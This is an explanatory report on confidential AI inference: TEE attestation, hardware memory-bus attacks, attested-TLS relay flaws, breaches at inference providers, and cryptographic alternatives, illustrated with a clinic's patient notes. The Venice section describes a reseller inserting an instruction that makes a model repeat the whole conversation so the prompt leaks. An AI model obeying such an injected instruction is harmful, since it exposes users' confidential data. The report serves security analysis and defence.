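Cohere's *Frequently Asked Questions About Model Vault Encrypted* calls the hardware slowdown modest but gives no figure. The GPU computes and uses its own memory at full speed, and most of the slowdown comes from encrypting data on the way between CPU and GPU. This suits language models because they normally move little data over that link during a request. A 500-token note is only a few kilobytes. The weights of an 8-billion-weight model take up 16 GB at 16-bit precision, but they normally cross the link only once, when the server starts.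 A provider that kept part of the weights in main memory and moved them to the GPU during each request would lose far more time.

If hardware and software together added 10%, the clinic's one-cent summary would cost 1.1 cents, compared with 95 cents with a FlashProve proof.

### What a matching hash leaves open

When the proxy finds a match, the clinic knows that the machine started with the software whose hash the provider published. The hashes would match even if that software sent a copy of every note to the provider.

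*Is private inference real yet?*, an independent checklist of providers, reported that in May 2026 the provider Phala was running its models on development versions of its system software. The measured start-up script gave the operator a remote login to the machine. Attestation worked as designed and covered that script, but no check by the client could have removed the operator's access.

Somebody therefore has to read the source code. Pattern Labs and Anthropic want every party whose secrets pass through the program to have access to its source code, which for a clinic means open source. If only the developer and the cloud operator can audit the code, the clinic still has to trust them. By contrast, NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* argues that companies can usually agree on signed software, allowed network connections and logging rules without unrestricted review of each other's code. It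 says that code handling regulated data may still need source review or an outside audit, and patient notes seem clearly to fall into that category.

Reading the source is not enough either, because a computer runs the compiled program. The company that compiles it, or an intruder on the build machine, could add a function that isn't in the published source. A reproducible build lets others detect this, because anyone who follows the published instructions gets a bit-for-bit identical file and can compare its hash with the reference value. Ordinary builds are rarely reproducible, since they often include the date or depend on the order in which files were processed. Pattern Labs and Anthropic point out that every stage must be reproducible, including packaging the compiled program into an image that the TEE can load. Where this is impossible, they suggest tools that compare the finished program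 with the source, which takes more expert judgement.

Reproducible builds cannot reveal a compromised library or compiler. If the published build instructions use one, everyone who follows them will get the same compromised program. Pattern Labs and Anthropic therefore advise starting from an empty image and adding only the components that the server needs.

The provider could also publish a clean program but give this one clinic a reference value for a different program. A transparency log makes that visible. It is a public list that the provider can add entries to but cannot quietly remove them from. The log's operator combines the hashes of all entries into a single short value, which changes if anybody alters an old entry, and outsiders can compare the values they receive. Cohere's proxy on AMD machines accepts a new set of reference values only if the set's signature ties it to Cohere's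 release process and to Rekor, a public log. Cohere could still release a program that copies notes, but it would have to enter that release in a permanent public record.

The log also matters when a court or government wants the data. *Private AI Clouds Are the Future of Inference* recounts that OpenAI had to produce 20 million user chats in a copyright lawsuit brought by the *New York Times*. Cohere says it would have nothing to hand over, because the decryption keys never leave the TEE and the service does not store prompts. A court might instead order a provider to change its software to collect future notes. The changed software would have a new measurement, and clients that check the log would reject the software unless the provider published that measurement there.

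Legitimate updates also change the measurement, and a client that accepts each new release automatically relies on other people to inspect that release in time. The provider NEAR AI records every change on a public blockchain. A strict client such as hermes can't connect after a change until its maintainers have reviewed and accepted the new hash. This is safer, but the clinic may be without summaries until then.

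### Which weights did the program load?

Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend a serving program that contains no secrets and can load many different models. The developer can then publish the program and keep the model private. But the program has the same measurement whether it loads the advertised model or a much smaller one, so attesting the program alone does not rule out model substitution.

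The provider can close this gap by including a hash of the weights in the measured configuration. The program hashes the weight file while loading it and stops if the result doesn't match the measured hash. In Cohere's service, any change to the model changes the measurement. If the weights are public, the clinic can compare this hash with the hash of the developer's file. If they are secret, the clinic can tell only that the model has not changed since last month, and cannot rule out a Hollow-LLM attack.

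Attestation has a practical advantage over proofs here because a TEE runs the ordinary floating-point program, including its random choice of words, and the clinic relies on the hardware to run it faithfully. The same check covers other promises about the serving code. If the source passes the whole note to the model and writes no logs, and the measurement matches that source, the clinic has good reason to believe its note was handled that way.

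### Protecting the weights from the cloud operator

A developer that rents servers has the same problem as the clinic. Administrators of those servers could copy its model, a worry that Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* (2025) raises alongside the privacy of users' data. Attestation lets the developer store encrypted weights on the operator's disks and release the key only to approved software. In Pattern Labs and Anthropic's design, a key management service holds the decryption key:

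1. The serving program starts in the TEE and creates a temporary key pair.
2. It sends the key service an attestation report that contains the temporary public key.
3. The key service checks the report and the measurement.
4. If they are in order, it encrypts the decryption key with the temporary public key and sends it back. Only the program in the TEE can open it and decrypt the weights.

The security of the weights depends heavily on who runs the key service. The easiest choice is the cloud operator's own service, under the developer's account. But an intruder who takes over an administrator's account could edit the release policy and decrypt the weights without attacking the TEE. The developer can avoid this by running the service on its own machine, but it then has to build that machine securely and connect it over the internet. It can also run the service inside the TEE, so that the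 key never leaves protected memory. A report by the research organisation RAND in effect requires this for its two highest security levels, which are meant to withstand theft by leading state hackers. For especially risky models, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest keeping the key service offline except when a server needs to load the weights.

The same method could let a hospital run a closed model in its own building. In a design from NVIDIA, the developer delivers the model fully encrypted, and the hospital supplies the machines and decides what inputs the model receives and where its answers go. The notes would stay on the premises, and the developer would still control the model's weights. However, the hospital would have physical access to the chips, and Cohere says its own design does not eliminate the risk of attacks that need deep physical access.

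A TEE can protect the weights without protecting the clinic's note, because the provider can decrypt the note before forwarding it to the TEE. The note stays confidential only if the clinic's own software encrypts it to a key held inside the TEE.

### The designs in use and on paper

The designs differ most in how much of their software outsiders can examine.

| Design | Status | What outsiders can check | What they cannot check |
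|---|---|---|---|
| Apple Private Cloud Compute | In use | Logged software releases, their binaries and part of the source | The full source and build process |
| Google Private AI Compute | In use | An attestation report | The software behind the measurement |
| Meta Private Processing | In use | The findings of an outside security review | Whether later versions are as sound as the one reviewed |
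| Anthropic's trusted virtual machines | Research sketch, 2025 | The published design | Any running system |
| OpenAI Private Inference | Alpha test | Attested environments, for pilot customers | A general release, which has no date yet |
| Cohere Model Vault Encrypted | In beta, according to Cohere's FAQ | Signed reference values and, according to Cohere, the source and builds | Some vendor firmware |
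| OpenPcc | Research prototype | The prototype's source and builds | Intel's and NVIDIA's hardware |

Among the large consumer services, Apple's Private Cloud Compute, which handles requests too demanding for the user's Apple device, lets outsiders inspect the most. In 2024, Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* invited anyone to download the released software, check the transparency log and run the server software in a virtual machine on a Mac. Apple also designed the routing so that an attacker who controls one server cannot steer a chosen person's requests to it. But Apple released source code only for certain key components, so outsiders can examine what is running but cannot rebuild all of it, as *OpenPcc* observes.

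*OpenPcc* also objects that Apple designs the chips, certifies them and runs the service, so users must trust one company for both the hardware and everything the hardware is supposed to guard against. In June 2026, however, Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* announced that some new workloads would run on Google Cloud, using NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs. According to InfoQ (2026), the certificate company DigiCert provides attestation independent of Google's own. No single company now controls every layer of those workloads, but users must trust more companies. Apple planned to publish an updated security guide later that year.

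Google's Private AI Compute combines AMD's SEV-SNP with TPUs, Google's own AI chips. It produces attestation reports, but *OpenPcc* found neither source code nor binaries to inspect. A user can confirm that the measurement is the one Google approved, but must trust Google about what the software does. The text of *OpenPcc* criticises Google, like Apple, for controlling both the service and the root of trust, yet its comparison table gives Google full marks for keeping them separate. The paper also gives its own system full marks in all seven categories.

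The security firm Trail of Bits has reviewed Meta's Private Processing, which serves AI features in WhatsApp. Such a review helps users who can't examine the software themselves, but it covers only the version the reviewers saw.

Anthropic's work with Pattern Labs is a set of design principles, with no code or service that an outsider could test. OpenAI has gone further and is testing a service, Private Inference, with a small group of business customers, as its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced on 25 November 2026. *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference* (Faisal, 2026) reports that prompts and responses stay encrypted on isolated, attested hardware, with a companion system to detect misuse. *OpenAI测试私密推理功能* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese news report, notes that OpenAI has not announced a price. OpenAI describes the controls as verifiable, but a clinic outside the pilot cannot yet test that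 claim.

Before relying on Cohere's service, a clinic should check the documentation's claim that the serving software is open source and reproducibly built. Kerner (2026), in *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference*, reported at the launch in September that Cohere *planned* to open-source the full serving stack. The clinic, or an expert it hires, can test the claim by trying to rebuild the current release and comparing the hash. Kerner was also unsure whether verification happens for each request or only at start-up. According to the documentation, the proxy verifies the server at the start of each session, and every response comes with an attestation certificate that the client can check and keep.

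OpenPcc is the only one of these designs that anyone can rebuild from source and run on hardware they can buy, but it is a prototype, and its developers tested it with a small model. *Introducing OpenPCC* (Mortensen, 2025) describes a different project with almost the same name.

Published code protects the clinic only if capable people examine it. In *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference*, Miller (2026) says they look for any place where the operator could change what runs, or what it can reach, without changing the attestation. Apple pays up to $1 million for the most serious flaws in Private Cloud Compute, and up to $100,000 for a way to run unattested code. A report from Apple (2026) covers Ernst & Young's examination of Apple's controls over the system that provisions its servers, for the year to April 2026. The smaller providers get much less scrutiny. For the software behind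 Phala, NEAR AI and Venice, Miller knows of one professional audit, in 2025, and no bug bounty. Volunteers do most of the checking.

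## How has attestation failed, and whom must users still trust?

In November 2026 serious problems came to light at Phala, NEAR AI and Venice, the providers whose software is checked mostly by volunteers. Intruders got into servers at Phala and NEAR AI, and a researcher found a way for Venice to read replies that its encryption was supposed to hide from it. None of this required defeating a chip, though researchers have done that too, mostly by attaching hardware to an opened server. Whether an attack requires opening the server matters to the clinic because far more people can send a server a request than can open it.

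### A device on the memory bus

The processor encrypts a confidential virtual machine's data before sending it over the memory bus, the wires that connect the processor to the memory chips. In autumn 2025 researchers published three attacks that use an interposer, a small circuit board that sits on this bus. A fourth, DDRop, followed in September 2026. In the table, DDR4 and DDR5 are the older and newer generations of server memory, and SGX is an Intel TEE that protects single programs.

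| Attack | Memory | Equipment | Method | What the researchers obtained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | DDR4 | About $1,000 | Listens | Forged reports that look like those of a genuine SGX program |
| Battering RAM | DDR4 | Under $50 | Redirects memory accesses | Protected SGX memory; false attestation on AMD SEV-SNP |
| TEE.fail | DDR5 | Under $1,000 | Listens | Secret keys from Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP, in some cases attestation keys |
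| DDRop | DDR5 | Under $200 | Drops writes | Protected memory and a false measurement on Intel TDX |

The details of WireTap and Battering RAM come from Keysight (2025), a test equipment maker, and the details of TEE.fail come from The Hacker News (2025), a security news site.

TEE.fail exploits the deterministic memory encryption used by Intel and AMD, according to the trade publication SC Media. The same value at the same address always gives the same ciphertext. If one address holds the bits of a secret key in turn, an eavesdropper sees one ciphertext for 0 and another for 1. The eavesdropper doesn't know which is which, but that leaves only two possible keys to try. According to Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025), the attacker must also have compromised the operating system's kernel, and the attack takes about three minutes.

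Anyone with an attestation key can sign a report containing any measurement. A dishonest provider could use an unprotected computer to run a program that copies notes, and send the clinic a report that describes the approved program. The clinic's proxy would find a valid signature and a matching hash. The key need not come from the provider's data centre, because the provider could buy a server with a genuine chip and extract the key in private. The researchers also used stolen processor keys to run AI workloads outside any TEE while passing NVIDIA's GPU attestation.

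Battering RAM and DDRop exploit a lack of freshness, meaning that the processor cannot check whether an encrypted value is the latest one. Suppose the processor overwrites "access allowed" in memory with "access denied". If an interposer discards that write, the processor later reads "access allowed" and cannot detect that it is out of date, because it is correctly encrypted. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) reports that the DDRop team used discarded writes to read another virtual machine's memory on TDX and to overwrite its launch measurement. They showed the memory reading only in TDX's default mode, but the article does not state that limit for the false measurement.

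AMD responded to TEE.fail in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), saying that physical attacks are out of scope for SEV-SNP and that it plans no mitigation. SC Media reports that Intel doesn't plan one either. AMD's position is consistent with the limit it had already set out in its technical documentation. But cloud companies sell confidential computing as protection against themselves, even though they control physical access to the servers.

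The risk to the clinic depends on who owns the servers. DDRop requires control of the server's software and brief physical access to the machine. If the provider rents from a large cloud company, the provider's engineers normally have no physical access, so an attack would need help from the cloud company's staff. A provider that owns its servers has both the control and the access.

### A report from the wrong machine

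An attacker can also leave the chip alone and relay a genuine report from a different machine. Most encrypted internet connections use TLS, a protocol that opens with a handshake in which the two sides agree on secret keys. Some confidential services send the attestation report during this handshake. In *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful*, Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues (2026) analyzed seven ways of tying the report to the connection. They used ProVerif, a program that searches a mathematical model of a protocol for attacks, and found that none of the seven prevents a relay.

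The seven methods each use one or more of four ingredients: the client's random number from the TLS handshake, a separate random number for attestation, the server's public key, and a value that TLS derives early in the handshake. A random number alone doesn't stop an impostor from forwarding it to a genuine machine, so Cohere's reports also cover the virtual machine's public key. But that protects the clinic only while the matching private key stays inside the virtual machine. According to slides by Sardar (2026), an impostor could get that key if somebody supplied it to the machine from outside or if a bug leaked it.

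The remedy is to attest after the handshake and include in the report a value that depends on the connection's secret. Suppose the clinic's connection to an impostor has the secret 417, and the impostor's connection to the genuine machine has the secret 902. The genuine machine puts a hash of 902 into its report. The clinic expects a hash of 417, finds a different one, and disconnects before sending the note.

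The flaw, CVE-2026-33697, has a severity score of 7.5 out of 10. Sardar and colleagues note that Heartbleed, a notorious TLS bug, had the same score, while TEE.fail has no CVE identifier. These scores don't measure how likely an attack is. According to OffSeq's *CVE-2026-33697*, an attacker would have to obtain the private key through physical access, a side channel or a flaw in how the processor runs instructions ahead of time. Sardar and colleagues consider that list too narrow. They mention that some AMD processors could signal success while returning numbers that weren't random enough, which might make a key predictable.

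Van Lare (2026), in *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real*, argues that the research broke one way of binding a report to a connection, not the hardware root of trust. Van Lare works for Anjuna, which sells a design that it says avoids the flaw, but the distinction is fair. With a binding that includes the public key, the attack still starts with a leaked key. The weak binding lets the holder of one temporary key pose as an attested machine, possibly without the client noticing.

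The affected systems include Edgeless Systems' Contrast, Meta's Private Processing for WhatsApp and Cocos AI, a confidential-computing system for AI. The Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group, archived its own vulnerable implementation in July 2026. In September, Privasys, another vendor, switched to performing attestation after the handshake. Sardar and colleagues wrote that month that Contrast and Meta's system were still vulnerable. In an April talk, Sardar (2026) said that the flaw had gone undetected despite an extensive audit by Trail of Bits, which reviewed Meta's service.

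### Faulty code inside the protected machine

NEAR AI's *Security Incident Report* (2026) describes a flaw in SGLang, the open-source program that NEAR AI used to run its models. The flaw let an outsider run code on one inference server without a stolen key or access to the building. On 8 November, the intruder could have watched the requests that this server was processing, including those in confidential mode. A clinic's note among them would have been readable, even though the chip was working as designed and SGLang was the program that NEAR AI had meant to run.

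The intruder reached other systems from that server and downloaded the account details of about 100 users. The intruder also took chat histories, settings and logs from 18 AI agents that ran outside any TEE. NEAR AI found no sign that anyone had read stored conversations from its chat service. The company explained that confidential computing protects data from the operator and the host, but not from a vulnerability in the software running inside the TEE.

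Miller traces the attack to a combination of two mistakes. SGLang's administrative function for updating a model's weights can run code contained in the data it receives. An administrator's password should protect this function, but NEAR AI's configuration did not set one. A bug in NEAR AI's proxy let an outside request reach the function. Attestation correctly confirmed this configuration, including the missing password.

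Apple's code has had flaws as well. *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026), by the security company Sentry, describes a flaw that the company's researcher found in Private Cloud Compute. It was a path traversal, in which a crafted file name leads the software outside its intended folder. The researcher received $150,000 for reporting it. At NEAR AI, which had no comparable reward, attackers exploited the flaw first.

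### Protection left switched off

The Phala breach came to light through an experiment with canary tokens, which are fake secrets that exist nowhere else. Moore (2026), in *Three breaches, endless leaks*, reports that a team at the security company Dragos sent AI services two million prompts containing these tokens. *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026) explains that each prompt held a unique web address and fake login keys for an empty Amazon cloud account. When somebody tried a key, the team could tell which prompt that person had read.

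The campaign ran from July to November 2026. Cornelißen (2026), in *Dragos*, reports that intruders had broken into at least three providers, the first by mid-July, and that none of the three knew until Dragos told them. Resellers also read prompts and passed them to companies that should not have seen them. They did this even with requests marked for zero data retention, under which a provider promises not to routinely store prompts and replies.

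On 22 November the aggregator OpenRouter announced that it had removed three providers. It also stopped listing 125 endpoints as eligible for zero data retention. By 1 December it had not named the providers. Miller writes that they were apparently AtlasCloud, GMICloud and Phala, and that Phala's traffic from OpenRouter had stopped after 11 November.

The breach at Phala is surprising because the company sells only inference in TEEs. According to Miller, the breached server was running in a developer bypass mode, so the TEE wasn't protecting the prompts. The intruder also had to get through Phala's monitoring dashboard, which was outside the TEE. Steve Phillips, an open-source developer, had already reported production traffic passing through software in bypass mode. Miller thinks the TEE should have stopped the attack if it had been used properly.

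A client can guard against this mistake by refusing to send anything without a valid report. But most of Phala's traffic came through OpenRouter, and a customer who sends an unencrypted prompt to an aggregator cannot check the machine that ultimately processes it. For that customer, a label such as "runs in a TEE" is only a promise by the provider, like a promise to delete logs.

Phala's *Post-Mortem* (2026) describes an earlier bug outside the TEE, in the company's cloud service, that let an attacker change other customers' confidential virtual machines on 31 May and 1 June. Attestation can reveal such a change if it alters the measured software, but only to a client that checks again afterwards.

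Canary tokens are a cheap way to test a promise of confidentiality from outside, which proofs of computation and statistical tests on replies cannot do. But they detect only thieves who use what they steal. Somebody who copied patients' notes and never touched the fake keys would go undetected, so Moore's three breaches are a minimum. Miller points out that providers with TEEs are overrepresented among the three, since together they carry at most 0.5% of OpenRouter's traffic. But one case is too few to show that they are less secure than other providers.

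### A key outside the encryption

Venice resells inference from NEAR AI and Phala and offers end-to-end encryption, which should keep Venice from reading prompts or replies. The user's software encrypts the prompt to a key held in the TEE. The TEE encrypts the reply to a key that the user's software supplies.

According to Miller, the researcher KTibow found that this reply key travels outside the encrypted part of the request. Venice's server rewrites the unencrypted part of every request, so an insider or an intruder on that server could replace the user's key with their own and read the reply. KTibow added that Venice or Phala could insert an instruction to repeat everything said so far, and the reply would then contain the prompt as well.

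This would expose the clinic's summary and note even though every attestation check succeeded. The attacker would need access to the reseller's server but not to the TEE. The clinic's software could prevent the swap by putting the reply key inside the encrypted message, where only the TEE can read it and any change would make decryption fail.

### What the volunteers missed

The relevant code at NEAR AI and Venice was public, so anyone could have found the flaws in advance. The company teemoon, which makes an Android app for NEAR AI, had reviewed every software image that NEAR AI had released since July. In August its reviewers noted that SGLang's administrative functions required no password, and in September they noted that only NEAR AI's proxy kept outside requests from reaching those functions. By teemoon's own account, they missed the function that could run code and the bug in the proxy,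 both of which the attack used.

Four volunteers, including Miller, had reviewed the same code at Venice since March without spotting the problem with the reply key. If each had worked independently and had a 50% chance of finding the flaw, all four would have missed it only one time in 16. But reviewers who follow the same method tend to miss the same flaws, so four reviews may catch little more than one would.

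On Buterin's scale, public code requires only a few of many people to be competent. The NEAR AI case shows that somebody at the provider must also act on what those people find. Teemoon had warned about the password more than two months before the attack began.

### The people who remain trusted

A clinic that checks every report correctly still relies on all of the parties below.

| Party | What it must do | Buterin's scale |
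|---|---|---|
| Chip makers | Guard the root signing keys and design chips without exploitable flaws | N of N |
| Firmware authors | Write sound firmware and sign only genuine updates | N of N |
| Whoever controls the building | Keep interposers out | 1 of 1 |
| Provider's engineers | Switch the protection on and configure it safely | 1 of 1 |
| Readers of the code | Find flaws and backdoors before attackers do | Few of N |
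| Author of the client software | Refuse to send the note if a check fails | 1 of 1 |

The chip makers are the only parties the clinic has no way to check. If AMD's root key leaked, or a court secretly compelled AMD to use it, the holder could certify a fake processor. Every client that accepts AMD's reports would then accept the fake processor's reports, whichever provider the client used.

Firmware includes microcode, low-level instructions that the chip maker can update. According to the blog Unmitigated Risk, Google disclosed in February 2025 that AMD's check of microcode signatures used an insecure hash, which made it possible to load malicious microcode under SEV-SNP. The blog also lists CacheWarp, a 2023 attack that defeated SEV-SNP's integrity protection with software alone. An operator could have attempted either attack without an interposer. Chip makers can often fix such flaws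 with an update, so the clinic's software should reject reports from machines with outdated firmware.

In a statement that Sardar and colleagues quote, Germany's information security office, the BSI, similarly says that confidential computing does not remove dependencies on other services, such as those that manage identities and keys.

### Three possible repairs

Clients could demand proof of where a machine is. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) traces the relay problem to the protocol's focus on which software runs rather than which server runs it. A data centre could publish a list of the chips installed there, and the clinic's proxy could reject reports from any other chip. This would make a key extracted from a second-hand server useless. The list wouldn't stop a technician inside the data centre, and the clinic would have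 to trust whoever compiled it. Response times are too coarse a measure of location to replace the list. Light travels about 200 km through fibre in a millisecond, so a one-millisecond round trip shows only that the machine is within 100 km.

Using machines from several vendors would protect integrity better than confidentiality. The clinic could send the note to an Intel machine and an AMD machine and compare the summaries, allowing for rounding. A forger would then have to defeat both. But both machines would read the note, so breaking either one would expose it. Some attacks, such as TEE.fail and DDRop, also work against both companies' chips. Requiring reports from both the processor and the GPU in one machine has the same limit, since stolen processor keys have been used to get past NVIDIA's attestation.

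Better memory protection would deal with the interposers more directly. The processor would keep a counter for each block of memory and raise it at every write, so an old copy of the block would no longer match. There would be too many counters to fit on the chip, so the processor would store them in a tree of checksums in ordinary memory and keep only the top of the tree on the chip. In a server with 512 GB of memory in 64-byte blocks, a tree with eight branches at each node would have 11 levels, compared with seven for 128 MB. A read could require a check at every level, although caching would avoid many of these checks.

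If the encryption of each block also depended on its counter, writing the same value twice would give different ciphertexts, and an eavesdropper would learn much less. Intel and AMD left freshness checks out so that they could protect more memory. According to The Hacker News (2025), the Battering RAM researchers expect no simple patch and think memory encryption needs a fundamental redesign. The clinic would have to wait for new processors and for its provider to buy them.

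None of these repairs would have helped at Phala, NEAR AI or Venice. Stricter clients, a password and a better message format would have helped more there, and all of them are much cheaper than a new processor.

### What attestation still prevents

Even so, attestation leaves an insider with fewer options. If the provider uses a TEE properly and the clinic's software checks the attestation, an administrator who wants to copy notes must exploit a bug in the attested code, attach a device to the memory bus, or change the program, which produces a new measurement that clients can see.

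Attestation can benefit a clinic by reducing the number of people who could read its notes. Suppose 50 employees could read the notes on an ordinary server, and each has a 0.1% chance of abusing that access in a given year. The chance that at least one does is about 4.9%. If attestation leaves only three people able to read the notes, because an interposer attack requires both physical access and control of the software, the chance falls to 0.3%. These numbers are invented, and they leave out insiders who know of a bug.

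Outsiders can also investigate a failure more easily. Because NEAR AI publishes its configuration, Miller could see that it contained no password. An ordinary provider's customers would have had to rely on the company's account of what went wrong.

The gain is smaller against outside attackers. An attested server that runs SGLang can still be attacked through a bug in SGLang. SGLang has to decrypt the note before the model can process it, so anyone who takes over SGLang can read the note too.

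## Can a provider answer a prompt it cannot read?

An attested server still decrypts the clinic's note, but two cryptographic methods avoid that step. With fully homomorphic encryption, the provider computes on the encrypted note and returns an encrypted summary that only the clinic can decrypt. With secure multi-party computation, several servers each hold a random-looking share of the note and compute the summary together.

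A zero-knowledge proof can hide the model's weights from the clinic, but it does not hide the clinic's note from the provider, which needs the note in readable form to run the model and build the proof. *Maverick* (Merbaum, Raeisi and colleagues, 2026) describes FlashProve as a system for integrity alone, where the server sees the prompt as it would in an ordinary service.

### Arithmetic on encrypted numbers

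A toy scheme for the digits 0 to 9 shows how a server can compute on ciphertexts. The clinic's secret key is 1,009. To encrypt 3, the clinic adds a small random multiple of 10, here 20, and a large random multiple of the key, here 7 × 1,009, which gives 7,086. To decrypt it, the clinic divides by 1,009, takes the remainder, 23, and keeps its last digit, 3. The 20 is called noise. Without it, every encryption of 0 would be an exact multiple of the key, and the provider could find the key as a common divisor.

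The clinic encrypts 2 in the same way, as 2 + 10 + 5 × 1,009 = 5,057. The provider can now calculate without the key:

- The sum of the ciphertexts is 12,143. The remainder is 35, so the clinic reads 5, which is 3 + 2.
- The product is 35,833,902. The remainder is 276, so the clinic reads 6, which is 3 × 2.

Multiplying the two ciphertexts turned remainders of 23 and 12 into a remainder of 276. If the provider multiplies by the first ciphertext again, the remainder should be 276 × 23 = 6,348, but that is larger than the key, 1,009. When the clinic divides by the key, it gets a remainder of 294 and reads the last digit, 4, instead of 8, the last digit of 3 × 2 × 3 = 18.

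Real schemes use a different construction and much larger numbers, but noise limits them too. After a certain number of multiplications in a row, the provider has to refresh the ciphertext by bootstrapping. It runs the decryption procedure in encrypted form, using an encrypted copy of the key, and gets a new ciphertext of the same value with less noise. Bootstrapping takes a lot of computation, so designers try to limit how often it is needed.

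Softmax and GELU are also hard to compute here. A prover can look up GELU in a table because it knows the input, but here the provider doesn't, so designers usually replace such functions with polynomials, which need only additions and multiplications. For example, the provider can approximate exp(−1), which is about 0.3679, as (1 − 1/8)⁸ ≈ 0.344 using three squarings. The approximation (1 − 1/1,024)¹⁰²⁴ ≈ 0.3677 is closer but takes ten squarings, and each one adds noise.

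Earlier surveys concluded that homomorphic encryption could not feasibly handle these functions. In *SoK*, Al Badawi, Alexandru and colleagues (2026) count 20 systems that have since run language models end to end, with up to 8 billion weights. All 20 use CKKS, a scheme that treats the noise as rounding error in the last digits. But only a fifth of the implementations run a standard model unchanged and encrypt the whole prompt. With one of the others, the clinic might get summaries from a retrained or altered model, or leave part of its note readable.

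### Splitting the note between servers

In multi-party computation, the clinic splits each number into random shares. Suppose two servers use only the last two digits of each number, *x* = 7 comes from the note, and *y* = 9 is a secret weight. The servers also hold shares of two random numbers, *a* and *b*, and of their product, *c*. Neither server knows any of the five numbers.

| Number | Server A's share | Server B's share | Last two digits of the sum |
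|---|---|---|---|
| *x* | 62 | 45 | 7 |
| *y* | 21 | 88 | 9 |
| *a* | 50 | 55 | 5 |
| *b* | 13 | 90 | 3 |
| *c* = *a* × *b* | 71 | 44 | 15 |

To add *x* and *y*, each server adds its own shares without needing to communicate with the other. Server A gets 83 and server B gets 33. These sum to 116, which ends in 16.

Multiplication takes one exchange of messages:

1. Each server subtracts its share of *a* from its share of *x*. The results are 12 and 90. The servers exchange them and learn that *x* − *a* = 2. In the same way they learn that *y* − *b* = 6. This tells them nothing about *x* or *y*, because *a* and *b* are random.
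2. Since *x* = *a* + 2 and *y* = *b* + 6, the product is *c* + 2*b* + 6*a* + 12.
3. Server A computes 71 + 2×13 + 6×50 + 12 = 409 and keeps 9. Server B computes 44 + 2×90 + 6×55 = 554 and keeps 54. Only one of them adds the 12.
4. The new shares add up to 63, which is 7 × 9.

Each multiplication uses up a fresh set of *a*, *b* and *c*. Some designs get them from a separate dealer. A dealer that told server A the value of *a* would expose *x*, so the clinic has to assume that the dealer doesn't collude with either server.

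Comparisons and exponentials take many such exchanges. *A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference* (Das, Azad and Saxena, 2026) reports that this makes nonlinear functions the main bottleneck in private inference, rather than matrix products as in ordinary inference. *SHAFT* (Kei and Chow, 2025) presents a protocol that keeps the number of exchanges constant.

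The clinic and the provider can be the two parties. The clinic then doesn't have to worry about collusion, but its own computer must take part in the whole calculation. If the clinic uses outside servers instead, they must not pool their shares. On Buterin's scale this assumption is "1 of N", because in the simplest designs one server that keeps its shares to itself is enough to protect the notes. The clinic couldn't tell if the servers pooled their shares. The notes could also be exposed without the servers colluding. The intrusions at Phala and NEAR AI came to light in the same month, and one intruder inside both could have recombined notes split between them.

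Most designs also assume that the servers follow the protocol. Of the 62 systems that Das and colleagues reviewed, 55 protect against servers that follow it but try to learn what they can. Only four are built for servers that may also send false messages.

### The price per token

The table gives the figures that Das and colleagues collected for four systems, along with their projections for a model with 70 billion weights. Times and traffic are for one generated token.

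| System | Method | Published, 7 to 13 billion weights | Projected, 70 billion weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIGMA | Two parties and a dealer | 23 to 38 s; 12 to 19 GB | 115 s; 58 GB |
| PUMA | Three servers | 164 s; 2.1 GB | 27 min; 21 GB |
| BumbleBee | Two parties, partly homomorphic | 832 s; 5.6 GB | 2.3 h; 18 GB |
| NEXUS | Homomorphic | 28 min, or 52 s in batches of 32 | 4 h, or 7.6 min in batches |

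SIGMA looks fastest partly because its figures leave out the work of the dealer, which must first deliver 255 to 419 GB of key material for each query. The other rows also differ in hardware, networks and guarantees. Das and colleagues compared all 1,891 pairs among their 62 systems and found only one whose published results were directly comparable.

A 100-token summary would take far too long for a waiting doctor. In *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs*, Pal, Zahran and colleagues (2026) ran SIGMA on a Llama model with 7 billion weights. Generating 100 tokens took about 38 minutes, with a prompt only a quarter as long as the clinic's note. With BumbleBee, the clinic would be one of the two parties, and 100 tokens would require 560 GB of traffic. The transfer alone would take about 12 hours on a connection of 100 megabits per second.

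An ordinary server generates a token from a 70-billion-weight model in tens of milliseconds. Das and colleagues put the overhead of private inference at that size at three to five orders of magnitude, and Al Badawi and colleagues put the gap for homomorphic encryption at roughly four. If the price rose in proportion to running time, a gap of four orders of magnitude would raise the price of the clinic's summary from one cent to $100, while a TEE that added 10% would raise it to 1.1 cents. That difference explains why providers sell private inference in TEEs, even though an interposer or a bug can defeat a TEE but not homomorphic encryption.

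The gap in size hasn't been closing either. The largest dense model anyone has run under full cryptographic protection still has 13 billion weights, a record set in 2024. A system named FLUTE reached 70 billion, but it encrypts only part of the computation.

The protection is still incomplete. The provider can usually see how long the note and the summary are. If the app also searches medical records or a database before it answers, the search needs separate protection. *SoK* (Yaluhin, 2026) found no design that keeps such a pipeline confidential from query to answer.

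### Much cheaper with public weights

In the example above, the servers needed *a*, *b* and *c* because the weight was secret. If everybody knows the weight is 9, server A multiplies 62 by 9 and keeps 58, and server B multiplies 45 by 9 and keeps 5. These shares add up to 63, and the servers didn't have to exchange anything. The same method works for a whole matrix of weights.

Two schemes from 2026 take advantage of public weights. With the scheme by Gupta and colleagues, the clinic would send its request to two servers, which may both cheat but must not collude. The clinic checks the result using information that the model's owner posts with the weights, so it also relies on the owner to post the right information. The servers do no more work than for ordinary inference, and the scheme is about 11 to 14 times faster than SIGMA. If that speedup held for the clinic's summary, the time would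 fall from 38 minutes to about three.

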